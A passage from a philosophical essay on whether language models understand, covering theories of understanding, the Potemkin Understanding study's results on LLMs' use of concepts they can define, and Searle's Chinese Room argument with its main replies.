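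*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes to measure how well models keep to such obligations. For example, someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't then deny that Paris is in France. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad ran a test closer to the dinner conversation. He asked the model Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then told it to assume a research finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgement it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". He concludes that such explanations are tools in our space of reasons and not yet clear participants in it. This is one reader's assessment of one answer, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

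The next day, the user opens a new conversation and asks for another menu. Unless the product has saved a note of the withdrawal, the model has no record of it and may recommend couscous again. At the same time, the same weights may produce the claim that couscous is safe in one user's conversation and the claim that it isn't in another's. A scorekeeper would need a separate account for each conversation. Poibeau makes a related point in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, that a model can succeed in referring to something and still produce false or unstable claims about it.

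This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hold a model to what it said earlier, but a weaker objection to the claim that the model understood the word "gluten" during the first conversation. If a man with severe amnesia forgets by tomorrow that he changed his mind today, we wouldn't conclude that he failed to see the contradiction when we showed it to him.

If the guest falls ill, the model can't compensate her, and it loses nothing by being wrong. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), when a model presents a finding as settled on thin evidence, readers use it as a premise in their own reasoning, and nobody answers for the conclusions they reach. Sometimes, though, there is someone to hold responsible. If an airline puts a chatbot on its website to explain refunds, passengers can reasonably take the airline to stand behind the answers. Sambrotta's doubts about proxy assertion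 are stronger for a general-purpose model.

But people can also be responsible for a statement without understanding it, or the reverse. A press officer can commit her company to a statement about polymer chemistry that she doesn't understand. A six-year-old may understand what "The stove is off" means, although a sensible adult wouldn't hold him responsible if he said it and was wrong. Brandom could reply that people hold the child to account in smaller ways, such as asking whether he checked, and that he learned to talk through such exchanges. That explains how children come to understand language, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to do so.

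It is unclear whether correction during training could supply the missing norm. If the developers penalise the model every time it calls couscous gluten-free, the standard for judging its answers is theirs. The corrections are also finite, so they fit many rules, including a strange one that bans couscous from dinner menus but allows it at lunch. The corrections a child receives have the same limitation, but according to Brandom, the rest of us go on treating her new answers as right or wrong, and she learns to do the same with our answers and her own.

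We already do the first of these things with language models, as the user did when she objected to the couscous. A model can do something like the second when it points out a contradiction in a user's argument. It is hardest to establish whether a model holds itself to a standard. If the model noticed the wheat while writing the shopping list and corrected the menu before anyone complained, that would be some evidence that it does, provided that noticing the wheat caused the correction.

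## What understanding requires beyond true belief

A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why it burned, and his father tells him. The boy now has a true belief with a good basis, since he relies on his father, who is well informed. He seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how a wire could start a fire, so he can't say whether a frayed lamp cord is dangerous too.

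The philosopher Duncan Pritchard used a case like this to argue that someone can know why something happened without understanding why. The boy knows enough about what the words mean, but he lacks explanatory understanding. A language model resembles him in one way, since in pretraining it learned about wiring from what other people had written.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Perhaps the boy just needs more knowledge. Philosophers who think understanding is a kind of knowledge, such as Paulina Sliwa and Stephen Grimm, can say that he knows one fact about the fire but not others, for example that a loose connection gets hot and that hot metal can set wood alight.

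Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a logic that makes this idea precise. Write $K_i$ for "person $i$ knows that" and $t:\varphi$ for "$t$ explains $\varphi$". Then knowing why and understanding why come out roughly as

$$\exists t\; K_i(t:\varphi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists t_1 \exists t_2\; K_i\big(t_2:(t_1:\varphi)\big).$$

The boy satisfies the first formula because he knows that the wiring explains the fire, but he doesn't satisfy the second because he doesn't know why faulty wiring would cause a fire. Wei treats knowing why as a minimal degree of understanding, with everyday, scientific and ideal understanding above it. This fits the way we talk, since we can say that a child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun if she mentions gravity, but deny that she understands it if she says no more in an astrophysics seminar.

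The second formula still describes something a person can know by being told. Suppose the father adds that loose connections get hot and set fire to wood. The boy could repeat this too and still see no danger in the lamp cord. A third explanation could fail in the same way. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise likewise accepts every statement Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion.

Pritchard also argued that someone can understand without knowing. In his example, you come home to find your house on fire and ask a man in uniform what happened. He is a real fire officer and correctly blames the wiring, but everyone else in uniform is on the way to a costume party and would have made something up. Many philosophers would say you don't know the cause, because you were lucky to ask the one real officer. Pritchard thinks you still understand why the house is burning, provided you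 know how wiring starts fires. Grimm denies that luck separates understanding from knowledge in this way.

That disagreement is about where a belief came from and how easily it could have been false. It matters little in the boy's case, because his source was excellent. He lacks what is usually called grasping, and there are several theories of what that is.

### Connections, explanations, abilities and compression

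Jonathan Kvanvig and Grimm hold that grasping a subject means seeing how the facts in it are connected. Queloz and Beckmann compare a novice driver with a mechanic in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026). The driver knows that she should pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, that the fluid keeps the engine from overheating, and that a stuck thermostat can block the fluid's flow, so he can work out which repair will help.

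Unlike the pupil who memorised the table, the pupil who can multiply sees connections of this kind. She knows that changing 12 × 12 to 13 × 12 adds another twelve, and that the answer couldn't be odd.

"Seeing" is a metaphor here, as it was when Lewis wrote of one thought being seen to be a ground for another. Queloz and Beckmann replace it with a mental model, an internal representation whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. Such a model can be tacit, so its owner need not be able to state it. Defined this way, grasping is something researchers could look for inside a person or a machine.

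Michael Strevens holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it. This explains why a chemist who attributed burning to the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, failed to understand burning, however coherent her ideas were. But his account does not define "grasp." Kareem Khalifa requires less for minimal understanding, which takes only a roughly correct belief about what explains an event. On his view, a person's understanding improves as she grasps more of the explanations and as her grasp becomes more like a scientist's knowledge.

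Suppose the teacher makes the first pupil memorise "because ten twelves are 120 and two twelves are 24". On Khalifa's account the pupil now understands a little, as the boy does, but on Strevens's he understands no more than before unless he grasps what he is reciting.

Alison Hills describes grasping as a set of abilities. Besides having the right beliefs about why something is so, a person who understands it can, in suitable circumstances:

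1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the information that explains it;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar information;
5. give the right explanation when told what happened;
6. give the right explanation of a similar event.

The boy can do the third and fifth items on Hills's list by remembering what his father said, but the fourth and sixth require him to handle a new case, such as the lamp cord. The first pupil fails at the same point, with 13 × 12. Hills's list doesn't specify how similar the new case should be. A pupil who can do 13 × 12 might be lost when asked for 1.3 × 12, and it would be harsh to say she never understood the first sum.

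Queloz and Beckmann object to identifying understanding with competence, as Brandom does. They argue that competence concerns what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding concerns how her mind is organised, and that two people with the same record may differ in ways that show up only in a new case. This is a good objection to judging people by their records, but it is less effective against Hills, because two people who would respond differently to a new case already have different abilities, even if no one has tested them. A better reason to distinguish understanding from competence is that competence can have sources other than understanding. Kepler could predict a planet's position because he had grasped the shape of its orbit, but Achilles wins battles mostly through strength and reflexes.

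Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory is that understanding is compression. A person understands something to the extent that she can produce useful information about it from a short description. Queloz and Beckmann give the standard test for whether a model $M$ compresses some data $D$, where $L$ is length in bits:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D).$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of whatever the model leaves to be recorded. A multiplication table up to 12 has 144 answers, and the first pupil has to store them all. A table up to 99 has 9,801, but the second pupil's method doesn't get any longer, and it leaves nothing to record. To store the misprinted 154, she would have to add an exception to the method, which is why the misprint stands out to her.

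Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. Kepler learned about planetary motion when he replaced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets with three laws. A stenographer who copied the records in shorthand would also compress them, but would learn nothing about planetary motion. Wilkenfeld can reply that shorthand yields no useful new information. Queloz and Beckmann instead treat compression as a by-product of understanding, since a good mental model makes events predictable and we don't need to store what we can predict.

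Their version applies directly to language models, because training to predict text is also training to compress it. The training error on each token, measured in bits, is the space needed to record that token. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever argues that predicting text very well requires understanding. He says that to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to follow the clues rather than guess a stock culprit. That depends on the story, since a reader who knows the genre can often pick the murderer without following the clues, by choosing the most helpful suspect.

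Human understanding also has to be simple enough to show to others and to teach. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a system trained only for accuracy does not face this constraint, and may end up with a model of the world that predicts well but that nobody can follow. Pretraining does not require a language model's internal workings to be simple, yet the text it learns from is full of simple explanations that people have written for one another. A model could therefore reproduce our explanation of an idea while relying on a quite different mechanism, or no real mechanism, when it has to use the idea.

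### Whether grasping has to be conscious

David Bourget argues that grasping something involves conscious experience. Someone who has never seen colour can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but doesn't seem to grasp this as other people do. He still seems to be missing something even if he learns to make the relevant inferences, such as that red things are coloured, that they aren't green and that a red tomato is ready to eat. Bourget concludes that consciousness explains the difference better than inference does.

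The case is persuasive about colour, but whether it carries over to explanations is less clear. The boy whose house burned down could have a vivid picture of the wire and the flames and still not know what to say about the lamp cord. What he lacks is on Hills's list, and we can specify everything on that list without mentioning experience. Brandom similarly says that students of mathematics should practise the moves until they master them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on.

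People can also have the experience of understanding without the abilities. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, people lowered their ratings. Bourget can reply that he means an experience that has the relevant content, as seeing red does, rather than a feeling of confidence. But it's hard to say what experience has the content that ten twelves and two twelves make twelve twelves. One pupil might picture rows of dots and another nothing, and we would expect both to get 13 × 12 right.

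Someone who finds Bourget convincing can accept every result below and still deny that any of them shows grasping. (Searle's objection to machine understanding also appeals to consciousness, though his main concern is linguistic understanding.) On the other accounts, we can learn something by testing.

### Testing the abilities on language models

Current language models can usually do all six things on Hills's list for an ordinary case like a house fire. They can explain in several ways how wiring starts fires, and warn a user about a lamp cord. But so many people have written about fires and lamp cords that the "similar" case may not be new to the model.

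Researchers have tried to get round this by altering well-known tests. In one test of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, which changes the right answer to popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could pass the original test and fail the altered one, which suggests a memorised answer. But Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implied, for example that the person could see the contents. Those failures had more to do with understanding transparency than with tracking beliefs. A model that fails an altered test may lack the understanding being tested, or may lack some other knowledge that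 the alteration requires.

### The Potemkin study

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether models can use what they can explain. If a pupil says in an exam that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, her teacher will normally conclude that she knows what a haiku is, without checking her verdict on a hundred poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in her own haikus. A correct definition rules out that mistake and the others people make.

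They then state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that humans can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

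So any human who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. But this guarantee covers only human interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no human does, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and, when asked, says that the word doesn't rhyme.

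"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts, including slant rhyme, the sunk cost fallacy and Pareto optimality from game theory (an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse). Each model first had to define the concept. It then had to classify examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

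The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows their error rates on the other tasks for the concepts they defined correctly. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on classification.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
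| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classification figures here are half the published ones. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled theirs so that random guessing would score 1, and their published overall rate of 0.55 is the doubled figure. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this makes the results look worse than they are. The complaint is fair, but the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which were never doubled.

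A second experiment tested whether the models were self-consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of the same concepts, then judged their own work in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In a third experiment, models made up questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both their answers and versions with a deliberate mistake. In 31% of cases, a model marked its own answer wrong or the altered version right. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But the test also counts cases where a model correctly catches its own slip in arithmetic, which wouldn't show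 misunderstanding in a person.

The argument about exams rests on a claim about people that looks too strong. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions. The first pupil could learn to recite "multiplication is repeated addition" and still be stuck on 13 × 12, so he too would have potemkin understanding. To test the claim, we would need to know how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks, which the study didn't measure. It only gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Despite its objections, the LessWrong post says people probably wouldn't fail 20 or 30% of the time, which seems right for classification.

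The writing tasks are harder to judge. One required a game with nine possible outcomes, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Many economics students who can define the term would get that wrong at the first attempt. Results also varied widely between subjects. Gemini-2.0 failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude-3.5 failed none of those on psychological biases. Each model gave only one answer per concept, so each of those results rests on about ten answers. For classifying biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three hired experts on a Reddit post, so a model could agree with the third expert and be marked wrong.

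Even so, the gap is too large and widespread for these problems to explain all of it. For these seven models, a correct definition was much weaker evidence of being able to use a concept than it would be for most people. Queloz and Beckmann think we ask people to explain things partly because it's a quick way to find out whether we can rely on them. This shortcut works when the explanation and the competence come from the same mental model, and the Potemkin results suggest that in these systems they often didn't.

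*Comprehension Without Competence*, also from 2025, claims that such a split is built into language models. It opens with Claude Sonnet 4 saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This is a strange choice of example, because the model failed both to make the comparison and to explain it. Its explanation was that "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which is a reason for the opposite answer.

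### Newer models

All seven models in the table are old by now. The closest thing to a repeat is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked each model to produce something with a certain property and later asked the same model whether the result had that property, rather than asking for a definition and then testing its use. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then fail to choose that answer.

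On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. This is similar to the second experiment in the Potemkin study, but we can't infer a trend from the two. GPT-4o, which gave the least consistent answers of any model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests. The same model can look confused or consistent depending on the concepts and the wording.

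Consistency was also a poor guide to reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and the more consistent models repeated more of them. This pattern holds across models but not across concepts within one model, so it rests on only ten cases. It may arise partly because some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would make them more consistent without making their medical answers more accurate. Whatever the cause, a false belief can be held consistently, as when someone always thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables.

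### What solving new problems shows

Models have become very good at problems that nobody has solved for them. Keller and Eisenmann report gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2025, *Gödel Test* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had produced nearly correct proofs for three of five new conjectures, which were chosen to be easy. The trial was small and informal, and other models have since overtaken GPT-5. GPT-5 did well when one straightforward line of reasoning was enough. It often succeeded by adapting a known proof, and it stayed close to the original even when another approach would have been more natural. Some of its failed proofs looked right on the surface.

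A model can't have recalled the answer to a problem that really is new. The quantity of training text also counts against recall. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four characters each, come to about 60,000 gigabytes. The model can't have stored all of that text word for word, though it has ample room for the answers to any particular exam.

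If a model isn't recalling a proof, it isn't using the first pupil's method, but it could be using one between his and hers. It could recognise a familiar type of problem and apply the usual trick without being able to tell when the trick doesn't work. Mathematicians also adapt old proofs, so adaptation doesn't show a lack of understanding. Understanding depends on whether the model would notice if a condition that the old proof relied on no longer held. We could test that by changing the conjecture slightly so that it becomes false and seeing whether the model still offers a proof.

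A correct proof is better evidence of understanding than a correct number, because every step has to follow from earlier ones. On Hills's account, someone who can produce proofs for many unfamiliar problems and explain them when questioned has most of what understanding mathematics requires. But this is evidence only about mathematics, and a high score in one subject is a poor reason to trust a model's explanations in another. In the Potemkin study, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those about psychological biases.

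## Searle's Chinese Room

A system could write a correct proof without knowing what any of its words mean. The American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that no system could know what its words mean just by running the right program. The argument concerns linguistic understanding, and Searle aimed it at programs that contained no statistics.

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Nothing in the story states whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't, and so did Schank's program. It could do this because the programmers had given it a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

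Some people claimed that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how humans understand stories. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attributed these claims to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as a tool for studying minds.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined running the program himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to hand back, identifying every character by its shape. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. They also give him stories and questions in English. His answers in both languages are as good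 as a native speaker's, but he understands only the English stories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists several forerunners. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could follow by hand without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 Soviet short story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

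Searle argued that if running the program doesn't give the man in the room any understanding of Chinese, it can't give a computer any either, since the computer has nothing that the man lacks. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he held that the computer understood nothing at all.

### The argument in premises

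Searle later set the argument out in steps. In the version in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics. Thoughts have meanings and are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

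Searle uses the room to support the third premise, because the man has all the syntax but no semantics. The first premise is about what a program is. The same program can run on very different hardware, even, in Searle's example, old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills.

Searle concluded only that running the right program doesn't guarantee a mind, which is a narrower claim than many readers assume. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon. His argument therefore leaves open whether a language model understands anything, but it implies that if one does, running the program can't be the whole reason. He also called it scientifically "out of the question" for an ordinary computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but he didn't claim that the Chinese Room argument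 showed this.

### The man, the system and somebody else

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and it may understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger", so the system wouldn't either.

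This answer assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this. In his example, part of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, though the cricketer couldn't solve them himself. Searle anticipated something like this and replied that the Chinese system inside the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English system knows about hamburgers. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese system knows only that, so Searle can't settle the matter by asserting it.

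Searle had a stronger point when he asked what reason there is, apart from its good answers, to think that the system understands. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand too, because we can describe digestion as processing information. But he overlooks how the Chinese answers depend on the story and the questions. If the hamburger in the story had delighted the man and he had left a large tip, the answer to "Did he eat it?" would change to yes. Nobody has found a description of digestion in which a stomach does anything comparable.

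According to the virtual mind reply, any understanding in the Chinese Room could belong to something other than the man or the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that David Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle. The program might also produce answers in Korean that reflect different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that any understanding the program creates belongs to a mind distinct from both the man and the machinery, and that there might be two such minds.

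The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that the man's work could create an understanding that never enters his own consciousness. Another possible objection is that a novelist can write dialogue for two characters with different memories without creating two minds. But unlike the man, the novelist knows what the dialogue means. Either the understanding behind the Chinese answers belongs to whoever wrote the rules, or the running program produces it, or the answers are good without anyone understanding them. Cole's reply leaves all three possibilities open, but it is enough to show that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove the absence of any understanding.

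*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) agrees that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the whole system fails to understand it, but argues that Searle has still shifted the burden of proof. Anyone who says that the system understands Chinese should explain how, given that the part handling the symbols does not. This seems fair. The paper also points out that Searle's comparison of the computer to a man credits the computer with too much. The man understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and wants to learn it, none of which we can assume about a processor.

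### Adding a body or copying a brain

Most of us learned what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them, so perhaps the computer needs a body. In the robot reply, it gets a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot, with more symbols to shuffle. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand Chinese.

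He also pointed out that the reply gives up strong AI, since it says that understanding takes more than a program. That is true, but someone who wants to know whether a robot could understand language may not mind giving up strong AI. His other answer again relies on what the man knows. If the robot ran amok and flattened half of Tokyo, we wouldn't convict the man inside, who was only following instructions about symbols. It would be just as odd to treat his ignorance of the streets as proof that the robot couldn't perceive them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, and that this doesn't show that every connection would fail. (Which connections, if any, give a symbol its meaning is the problem of symbol grounding.)

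In another reply, the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the story. Searle thought this an odd defence of strong AI, whose appeal was that we could study the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and the answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

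By this stage the argument barely depends on the man. It relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, and someone who knew no biology might feel the same about nerve cells. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes this point when he says that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains don't understand, since a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

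A variation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is harder for Searle. A patient called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each one with a device that Searle controls remotely from the room and that responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Otto's speech never changes. If he stops understanding English at some point, he will go on saying that he understands it, and nobody, apparently including Otto, will notice. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described this outcome in his comments on Searle's 1980 article. Searle could accept it without contradiction, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of an intuition about pipes.

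According to the other minds reply, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we should judge a computer in the same way. Searle replied that he wasn't asking how we know that others understand, but what we attribute to them when we say they do. He was right that behaving as if you understand is different from understanding, since a pupil who recites "144" from memory when asked for 12 × 12 gives the same answer as one who has worked it out.

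It remains unclear what could count as evidence of understanding. Searle said that we attribute thoughts to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they have eyes and noses like ours. He would also attribute thoughts to a convincing robot, until he learned that it ran on a formal program. But learning this is a reason to change our minds only if his argument already succeeds.

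Some critics add that if a system without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could never have favoured understanding. This objection is weaker, because selection acts only on traits that organisms actually have. A mechanical pump could circulate blood as well as a heart does, but hearts are still useful to the animals that have them. Brains may produce intelligent behaviour through understanding, even if something else could produce the same behaviour without it.

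### The luminous room

Two philosophers who agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese nevertheless rejected his argument. Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), replied with an argument of the same form:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not luminance, and are not enough to produce it.
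4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had taken a magnet into a dark room, waved it about, and pointed out that the room stayed dark. His demonstration would have made the third premise look obvious, and the premise is false. The magnet does produce waves, but much too slowly for anyone to see them. The length of a wave is its speed divided by its frequency:

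$$\lambda = \frac{c}{f}.$$

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so a magnet waved once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long. Visible light has waves less than a thousandth of a millimetre long.

The Churchlands argued that the Chinese Room could seem empty of meaning even if handling symbols in the right way does produce meaning. They thought our impression of the room was poor evidence because we know very little about how meaning arises. They also accused Searle of begging the question, since his third premise just denies the hypothesis of strong AI that the right syntax is enough for semantics.

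Searle answered that the two cases differ because waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas a formal symbol's only effect is to bring about the next step of the program. He added that symbols have no meaning of their own. In the room, he could decide that the characters stood for chess moves, and somebody watching through the window might read them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols would make one reading correct. He therefore regarded the third premise as a logical truth.

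If it is a logical truth that syntax isn't enough for semantics, Searle doesn't need the room to support it. If it isn't, the room shows only how things seem to the man inside. Searle's case is strongest for symbols on paper, which have no effects and no fixed meaning. But a running program is a physical process, as several critics have pointed out. David Chalmers parodies the argument by saying that recipes are syntactic, that syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. Searle has a good reply, which is that a cake is crumbly partly because of the flour and butter, whereas strong AI is the view that a program's material doesn't matter. So the parody shows that running a program is different from writing one down, but it doesn't show that any material able to run the program will do.

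Searle's point about chess is also less damaging to a running program than to a page of symbols, because an alternative interpretation would have to fit everything the program would do with any input, as well as what it has done. In the 1990s Searle went further and claimed that the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, since people can interpret anything as computing. Ned Block and others replied that a real computer, unlike a wall, would have done something different if someone had pressed a different key. This reply rules out the wall, but perhaps not every strange interpretation, since Kripke's sceptic argues that even a person's use of "plus" fits more than one rule.

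### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The belief that it's raining and the sentence "It's raining" are both about the weather, but Searle thought they have this property in different ways. Ink on paper is about rain only because people use it to say so, so the sentence's intentionality is derived, while the belief's is original. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he grounds the meaning of language in the "more biologically basic" intentionality of the mind or brain.

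On this account, a computer's symbols are like ink on a page in that they have meaning only to people. A calculator's "4" means four to the engineer who built it and the customer who uses it, but it means nothing to the calculator.

Searle held that brains produce original intentionality through their causal powers, much as mammary glands produce milk. Simulating lactation produces no milk, and simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He argued that anything else with a mind would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, though not necessarily neurons, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast.

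Searle never said which of the brain's powers produce meaning, so we can't check whether a given machine has them. The Churchlands note that brains can also smell bad when they rot, and nobody thinks an artificial mind would have to do that. They describe a silicon retina, developed by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, that responds to real light much as a cat's does, without any of the chemicals in a cat's eye. Searle's examples of simulation don't help his case much. A simulated storm isn't wet, but an artificial heart really pumps blood, and he needed to show that understanding is more like being wet than like pumping.

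Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction altogether. One of his examples is a drinks machine built in the United States, which goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc of the right size puts it into that state, we say the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight as an American quarter, the same state indicates a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. The machine's insides haven't changed, but the state's meaning has, because it depends on the job people have given the machine.

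Dennett held that human thoughts get their meaning in a similar way. Natural selection built us, in effect, as survival machines for our genes, and our internal states mean what they do because of how they help keep us alive. He concluded that our intentionality is derived too, and that nobody has original intentionality.

Critics object that Dennett treats natural selection as if it were a designer. An engineer can give a machine meaning because she has purposes, but selection has none. Dennett accepted that genes have no intentions, but thought that meaning could come from them anyway. If he is right, a mindless process can give states their meaning, and it is hard to rule out in advance that training a network could too. If he is wrong, the comparison with machines fails and Searle's distinction stands.

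Searle could also say that people know they are thinking about a hamburger without having to look up the history of their species. Dennett replied that this confuses having a meaningful state with being aware of what it means. Searle later linked the two closely, holding that states with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. But the thought experiment doesn't establish this further claim. Someone could agree that the man feels no understanding of Chinese and still think that a program can understand without feeling anything.

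### What the argument implies about statistics

Searle's argument can't support the claim that language models don't understand because they are only statistical, though people sometimes cite it for this. He was responding to programs whose rules Schank's group wrote by hand, and some of those rules captured sensible inferences, such as that a customer who storms out over a burnt hamburger probably hasn't eaten it.

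The man's rules could be rules of logic. Suppose the book tells him to write down the string for Q whenever he has the strings for "if P then Q" and "P", but doesn't tell him what any of the strings mean. He will draw only valid conclusions without knowing what they are about. If Searle is right, a program that reasons perfectly understands no more than a table of word pairs does. Defenders of language models therefore can't answer him by proving that a model infers rather than associates.

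The man has a reason to write each character, because the book tells him to, but that is not a reason to believe that the customer left his hamburger. None of his beliefs is based on the story. Whether the answers depend on the story in the right way is a separate question about how the rules work, and he may be the person least able to answer it.

### Replacing the rulebook with weights

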